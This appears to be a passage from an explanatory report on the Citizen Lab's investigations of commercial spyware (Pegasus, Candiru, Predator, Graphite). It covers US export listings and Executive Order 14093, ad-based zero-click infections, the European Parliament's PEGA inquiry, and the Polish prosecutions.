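The order also requires the director of national intelligence to produce an assessment of foreign commercial spyware every six months that includes open-source information. Published forensic reports are an obvious source, but the assessments are classified, so nobody outside the government can tell how much they rely on the lab's findings.

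### NSO got cheaper, and the market grew

Scott-Railton told Congress that the listing had already reduced investors' interest in spyware companies. In the autumn of 2025, NSO confirmed that American investors had bought control of the company. SC Media's *US investment firm acquires NSO Group* puts the price at tens of millions of dollars. The sale is consistent with Scott-Railton's claim, but by then a court had also found NSO liable in WhatsApp's lawsuit.

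The companies' own spending is better evidence that the listing hurt them. NSO spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying in the United States between 2020 and 2024, though some of that came before the listing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump*. Candiru hired a Washington law firm between 2021 and 2024 with the stated aim of getting off the list, according to lobbying disclosures cited in Tech Policy Press' *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties*.

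None of this shrank the industry. Scott-Railton had warned in 2022 that if NSO went bankrupt, other companies would try to fill the gap. In April 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that some 100 countries had access to spyware and similar intrusion tools, and Michigan Public reports that the number of governments adopting spyware is growing. NSO didn't stop either. The Citizen Lab found that someone had used NSO's Pegasus to hack the University of Belgrade's rector in 2026.

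Candiru appeared again in an October 2026 report by Deibert, Bill Marczak, Scott-Railton and three other colleagues. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) describes how spyware companies reached their targets through ordinary online advertising. When someone opens a web page or app, advertisers usually bid for the space in an automatic auction, and bidders receive information about the person and the device. Discover-Tech, an Israeli company that presented itself as an advertising business, used this system to recognise particular people and show them its ads. An ad could then direct the device to a spyware company's servers. This zero-click attack began as soon as the ad loaded.

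Citizen Lab concluded with high confidence that attackers had used targeted ads to infect devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera with Candiru's spyware. It called its report the first technical demonstration of real infections through such ads. Attackers targeted at least 45 Al Jazeera devices in 2024 and 2025. Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, wrote that the ads had infected devices belonging to at least 45 journalists, but EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure isn't a count of confirmed infections.

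Confiant, an advertising security company in New York, also tied some of the ads to Candiru in its own investigation, published the same day. Discover-Tech's ads reached more than 120,000 websites and 75,000 apps, but Confiant said the ones it linked to Candiru were a tiny fraction of the total, according to *Israeli firm used online ads to run vast spy operation, researchers say* (Satter, 2026).

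The report is discouraging for US policy. More than three years after the listing, Candiru was still attacking journalists, and Discover-Tech had given it a way into advertising platforms run by American companies, including Google and Comcast. Confiant also found signs that the ads had appeared on US Defense Department networks. The ads alone don't prove an attempted hack, but if investigators found that a foreign client had tried to break into devices on those networks, Candiru's product could fail the first test in Biden's order. Google and other major platforms have since blocked Discover-Tech.

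### The order and the listing under Trump

The most public test of the order has been a $2 million contract that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed in 2024 with the American subsidiary of Paragon, which makes the spyware Graphite. The Biden administration quickly paused the contract to check whether it complied with the order. The Trump administration revived it in August 2025, and ICE closed it on 20 January 2026.

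The Citizen Lab had found Graphite on European journalists' phones two months before the revival, so its evidence was directly relevant to the second test. The revival doesn't prove that officials ignored it. Paragon said it had ended its Italian contracts after the authorities declined its help in determining whether a client had used the tool against a journalist, and under the order, agencies must consider such steps. Without knowing the government's reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether the test worked as Biden's officials intended.

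After the contract was closed, it was still unclear whether ICE used spyware. On 1 April 2026 its acting director, Todd Lyons, told Democratic lawmakers in a letter that he had approved a tool, which he didn't name, for Homeland Security Investigations, the agency's criminal investigation arm. He justified the approval by saying that fentanyl is exceptionally lethal and that foreign terrorist organisations thrive on encrypted platforms. Encryption does defeat ordinary wiretaps, and agents can get around it by hacking a suspect's phone. Privacy lawyers replied that the letter didn't make clear whether agents were getting warrants.

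Lyons also wrote that he had certified the tool's compliance with the order, according to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). Under the order, though, only the secretary of homeland security can certify a product for the department, and the secretary can't delegate the task, so Lyons's certification would not be enough by itself. The department told NPR in May that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or its new American owner, but wouldn't say whether ICE could still get Paragon's tools through a third party.

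Elsewhere the administration has been loosening restrictions. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions that the Biden administration had imposed in 2024 on three people tied to Intellexa, the company behind the Predator spyware. Two months later, a Greek court convicted one of the three in connection with Predator abuses in Greece.

NSO hopes for similar treatment. Its new chairman, David Friedman, was Trump's bankruptcy lawyer and then his ambassador to Israel. The Biden White House had warned American companies against acquiring NSO. Scott-Railton raised concerns when the sale went through, saying in Citizen Lab's *John Scott-Railton on New NSO Group Ownership* (2025) that Pegasus creates an "unbearable temptation for abuse" and that a police department using it on Americans would threaten their basic freedoms.

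So far the formal restrictions have held. NSO was still on the Entity List in June 2026, and Reuters described Candiru as blacklisted that October. ICE treated Executive Order 14093 as binding when it claimed in April to comply with it. According to DAWN's *U.S. Commerce Department Do Not Remove Israeli NSO Group from Blacklist*, NSO would have to convince the committee that listed it that it has stopped the conduct Commerce objected to before it could be removed.

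Friedman wants to recruit American law enforcement agencies as customers, and Tech Policy Press argues that this depends on getting NSO off the list. Legally, NSO may not need to wait, because the listing doesn't forbid anyone to buy Pegasus and the order doesn't apply to state and local police. The practical obstacle to serving American customers is that NSO needs a licence to get American equipment and software, and officials refuse these licences by default.

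## What did the European Parliament's inquiry take from the Citizen Lab, and what came of it?

The European Parliament investigated governments that bought spyware, while Washington acted mainly against the vendors. The Parliament's inquiry committee, known as PEGA, said in its final report, *Report of the investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration* (2023), that most EU governments, and possibly all of them, had bought spyware.

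Parliament set up the PEGA committee on 10 March 2022 to look for breaches of EU law and for "maladministration", which includes negligence, avoidable delay and refusal to provide information. Such a committee can hold hearings, visit countries, send questionnaires and commission research, but it can't compel governments to testify. Many governments told it little or nothing. Poland's interior minister declined an invitation, and Polish ministries wouldn't meet the committee's delegation. NSO told the committee more than some of its customers did. It said it had sold Pegasus in at least 14 EU countries and had ended two of those contracts, but it didn't name the countries. Because many governments shared so little, PEGA relied heavily on victims, journalists and forensic researchers.

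### What prompted the inquiry

The final report opens with the Pegasus Project, the journalists' investigation of July 2021, and presents the committee as a response to the scandal that followed. The committee's mandate singled out Poland and Hungary, according to Lawfare's *PEGA Committee Votes on Spyware Recommendations*. The Hungarian evidence came from the Pegasus Project, which identified more than 300 possible targets there. The Citizen Lab contributed more to the Polish evidence. In December 2021, the lab and the Associated Press revealed that attackers had used Pegasus against an opposition senator, a lawyer and a prosecutor.

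The lab published its Greek findings on 28 March 2022 and its Spanish findings on 18 April, the day before PEGA began work. Both came too late to explain Parliament's decision to open the inquiry, but they could still affect what the committee investigated.

### Poland and Greece

The Polish senator, Krzysztof Brejza, was running the main opposition party's campaign for the 2019 parliamentary election. Attackers hacked his phone 33 times between April and October that year. PEGA reports allegations that state television broadcast doctored versions of his stolen text messages. The lawyer, Roman Giertych, represented the opposition leader, Donald Tusk. Attackers hacked his phone 18 times, mostly just before the election.

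The forensic evidence couldn't show who had ordered the attacks. Other evidence pointed to the government, which first denied buying Pegasus, then admitted it in January 2022. A former head of the state audit office produced invoices showing that 25 million złoty for the purchase had come from a fund for victims of crime. PEGA concluded that Pegasus was "an integral and vital component" of a system for watching the government's opponents.

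The prosecutor, Ewa Wrzosek, took her case to court, which ordered an expert opinion from the Citizen Lab. The prosecutor's office refused and chose another expert, who couldn't link any infection to Pegasus. That finding doesn't show that her phone was uninfected. The office's refusal kept the lab's evidence out of an investigation that the government's own prosecutors controlled.

In Greece, the lab found Intellexa's Predator spyware on the phone of Thanasis Koukakis, a financial journalist. The infection lasted from July to September 2021. Greece's intelligence service had tapped his phone by conventional means in 2020. It asked to end the tap on the same day that Koukakis asked the communications regulator whether anyone was monitoring him. The government later changed the law so that the regulator couldn't tell him.

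The European Parliament's own IT staff, not the Citizen Lab, uncovered the Greek case that did the most political damage. In June 2022 they checked the phone of Nikos Androulakis, a member of the Parliament who led a Greek opposition party, and found a malicious Predator link that he hadn't clicked. The Greek regulator then established that the country's intelligence service had also been tapping his phone. The head of the service resigned that August, as did the prime minister's nephew, who handled the government's contacts with the service.

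Greece has denied buying or using Predator. The best evidence connecting the state's wiretaps to the spyware is the case of Artemis Seaford, who worked for Meta. The intelligence service began tapping her phone in July 2021. She later received a fake text, within minutes of the genuine one, that gave the correct details of her vaccination appointment and asked her to confirm it. Its link installed Predator, and the Citizen Lab confirmed that her phone was infected for at least two months from September 2021. The sender knew what was in her messages, as the intelligence service would have known from its wiretap. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but it doesn't identify the sender.

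PEGA took much of the lab's work from news reports. Its footnotes cite the Associated Press, the Guardian and the Greek outlet Inside Story for the lab's findings on Poland and Greece. On Cyprus, it cites the lab's own publications, including one that identified 25 governments as clients of Circles, a surveillance company that had merged with NSO.

### The Catalan report and its critics

Citizen Lab's *CatalanGate* (2022) was the largest of the lab's European cases. It found that attackers had targeted or infected at least 65 people, 63 with Pegasus and four with Candiru's spyware, including two with both. Those targeted included Catalan presidents, legislators, lawyers and members of the European Parliament. Greens/EFA's *Parliament calls for end to surveillance spyware* (2023) names two of the group's own members, Diana Riba and Jordi Solé, among the politicians targeted, so PEGA was partly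 investigating attacks on Parliament itself. The lab also found a zero-click flaw in Apple's iOS that nobody had described before.

Deibert was one of the report's eight authors. They didn't attribute the operation to a particular government, but wrote that circumstantial evidence suggested "a strong nexus with the government of Spain" (quoted in Spain in English, 2022). They cited the victims' identities, the timing, and reports that Spain was an NSO client.

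Critics objected to how the lab had selected its cases, questioned the independence of Elies Campo, a Catalan co-author, and complained that outsiders couldn't check the evidence. In *The Pegasus spyware scandal*, a critical review of the report, Olivas Osuna (2023) puts "victims" in quotation marks.

The lab found its cases with the help of Catalan civil society groups, so its sample can't show how common spyware was in Spain or whether Catalans were more likely to be targeted than anyone else. Olivas Osuna also describes press reports that Morocco may have spied on more than 200 Spanish phones, including those of the prime minister and the defence minister. Some Pegasus attacks in Spain may therefore not have come from the Spanish state. This slightly weakens the attribution to Spain, but it doesn't affect whether a particular Catalan's phone contained traces of Pegasus. Doubts about Campo's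 independence concern whom the lab approached and how it presented the results. They would affect the forensic findings only if he had influenced the examination of the phones.

The complaint about outside checking does apply to the forensic findings. The lab's best answer is that Amnesty International endorsed its method, as ElNacional.cat reported, although that is weaker support than re-examining every phone. The lab corrected one of the cases in December 2022, and the total remained at least 65. The correction doesn't justify dismissing the other cases, but it shows why independent checks matter.

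In May 2022 Paz Esteban, the director of Spain's intelligence service, told a closed parliamentary committee that the service had spied on 18 people in the independence movement with a judge's approval, according to press reports at the time. The government dismissed her within days. Her admission makes it hard to argue that the lab was wrong to suspect the Spanish state. The judge's approval also means some of the surveillance may have been lawful. Even if all 18 were on the lab's list, at least 47 others have no official explanation.

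### What Parliament asked for

PEGA adopted its report in May 2023. On 15 June the full Parliament adopted a recommendation to the EU's other institutions by 411 votes to 97, with 37 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Recommendation to the Council and the Commission* (2023).

Parliament wanted governments to use spyware only in exceptional cases and for a limited time, under common EU standards that would restrict whom police could target and give victims real legal remedies. It also wanted a common definition of national security, which some governments had invoked when they refused to comment on their use of spyware. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, but PEGA noted that the EU's Court of Justice has held that a government can't exempt itself from EU law merely by invoking national security. A tighter definition would make it harder for a government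 to describe the surveillance of a senator's election campaign as a security matter.

PEGA also proposed an EU Tech Lab to help with research, investigations and forensic analysis. The Citizen Lab does all three, and PEGA had just spent a year depending on outsiders for them. The resemblance suggests that the Citizen Lab was a model for the proposal, though Amnesty's Security Lab does similar work.

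PEGA also set conditions for governments to meet by the end of 2023 if they wanted to keep using spyware. They were to investigate alleged abuses fully, bring their rules into line with EU law, commit to involving the EU police agency Europol, and withdraw export licences that broke EU rules. European Business Review's *EU Parliament calls for ‘de facto moratorium’ on spyware* (2023) notes that none of this was binding. Amnesty International was disappointed that PEGA hadn't called for an immediate moratorium on sale and use. The Citizen Lab asked Canada for such a moratorium that same June, so Parliament did less than the lab wanted on this point.

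The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, could get little information from governments. It asked Greece and Cyprus about reports that a private jet had carried surveillance equipment to a Sudanese militia, and PEGA, the Parliament's inquiry committee, recorded that the Commission had received no answer.

The EU did restrict the use of spyware against journalists in the European Media Freedom Act, adopted in 2024. The act generally requires a serious crime and prior approval from a judge or another independent authority. PEGA may have helped strengthen these provisions, but it can't have originated them, because the Commission had already proposed the act, with a definition of spyware, in September 2022. The act would protect a journalist like Koukakis, but not Brejza or most of the Catalan politicians.

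### Poland after the change of government

In Poland, the evidence led to little until the government changed. A Warsaw court ordered prosecutors to investigate Wrzosek's case in September 2022, but PEGA found that they then took no meaningful steps. The ruling Law and Justice party lost power in the 2023 election, and Tusk became prime minister. On 22 April 2024 the prosecutor general set up a team to investigate Pegasus, according to *Informacja o stanie postępowań dotyczących stosowania systemu Pegasus*, a statement from the national prosecutor's office (Prokuratura Krajowa).

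The Polish state could see far more of the spyware's use than any outside lab. Smalley (2026) reports in *NSO Group had ‘full access’ to data collected through spyware* that prosecutors allege the former government used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. The Citizen Lab had detected Polish infections as early as 2017 but could not tell whose phones they were.

On 1 December 2026 prosecutors announced charges against nine people. The suspects include former heads of the internal security agency, military counterintelligence, the police and the anti-corruption bureau that ran Pegasus, according to The Hacker News' *Poland’s PM Says NSO Group Had Full Access to Data* (2026). Maciej Materka, the former counterintelligence chief, denies the accusations and says his duty was to give his officers the best tools.

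Parliament discussed the final report of its own Pegasus inquiry the same day. According to Monroy (2026), in *Pegasus scandal in Poland*, the report names the people the inquiry considers politically responsible, including the former national prosecutor Bogdan Święczkowski. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, then alleged that Święczkowski had requested the surveillance of Giertych and received weekly reports on his private conversations and privileged legal matters. If Żurek is right, investigators have found who wanted Giertych watched, which the lab could not have learned from examining his phone.

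Żurek was following up a 2 December post in which Tusk wrote that Pegasus's Israeli owner "had full access to the information collected in this way". NSO has long said that only its clients operate the system and that its staff can't see the information clients collect. The company didn't respond to questions about Tusk's claim, according to Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*.

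Tusk's claim builds on a technical analysis by the internal security agency, which prosecutors published in October. Smalley (2026) reports in *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government* that the analysts found NSO alone controlled the server that infected phones, and that the anti-corruption bureau lacked passwords for many administrator accounts. The stolen data also left Poland through a network of servers that NSO managed.

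These findings are hard to reconcile with NSO's claim that clients alone run Pegasus. Amnesty told Starks that NSO's internal documents also show the company operating the delivery and relay servers and monitoring customers' systems. But if the data was encrypted and only the Polish bureau held the key, NSO could have passed it along without seeing the contents. Tusk is also a political rival of the accused and says he was a victim himself. The published findings make access plausible and show that Poland couldn't rule it out, but they don't establish the "full access" he alleges.

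### Fewer answers elsewhere

In *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite*, Paganini (2026) describes European victims who face years of litigation and learn little because governments treat the surveillance as a matter of national security.

Greece also held a parliamentary inquiry, which lasted about a month in the autumn of 2022. The governing party had a majority on the committee, which declined to call Koukakis and classified some 5,500 pages of documents. The data protection authority later traced about 300 Predator-related text messages to roughly 100 recipients, and fined Intellexa €50,000 for obstructing its work. The conviction of an Intellexa associate in February 2026 went further than anything PEGA had seen, but it doesn't settle whether the Greek state was the customer.

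In Hungary, a senior member of the ruling party acknowledged in November 2021 that the government had bought Pegasus, but insisted that it had never used the spyware against Hungarian citizens. PEGA visited in February 2023 and found the official explanations very unconvincing. The law at the time barred the authorities from telling people that they had been under surveillance, so a Hungarian who suspected Pegasus had to rely on a leaked list or an outside forensic lab.
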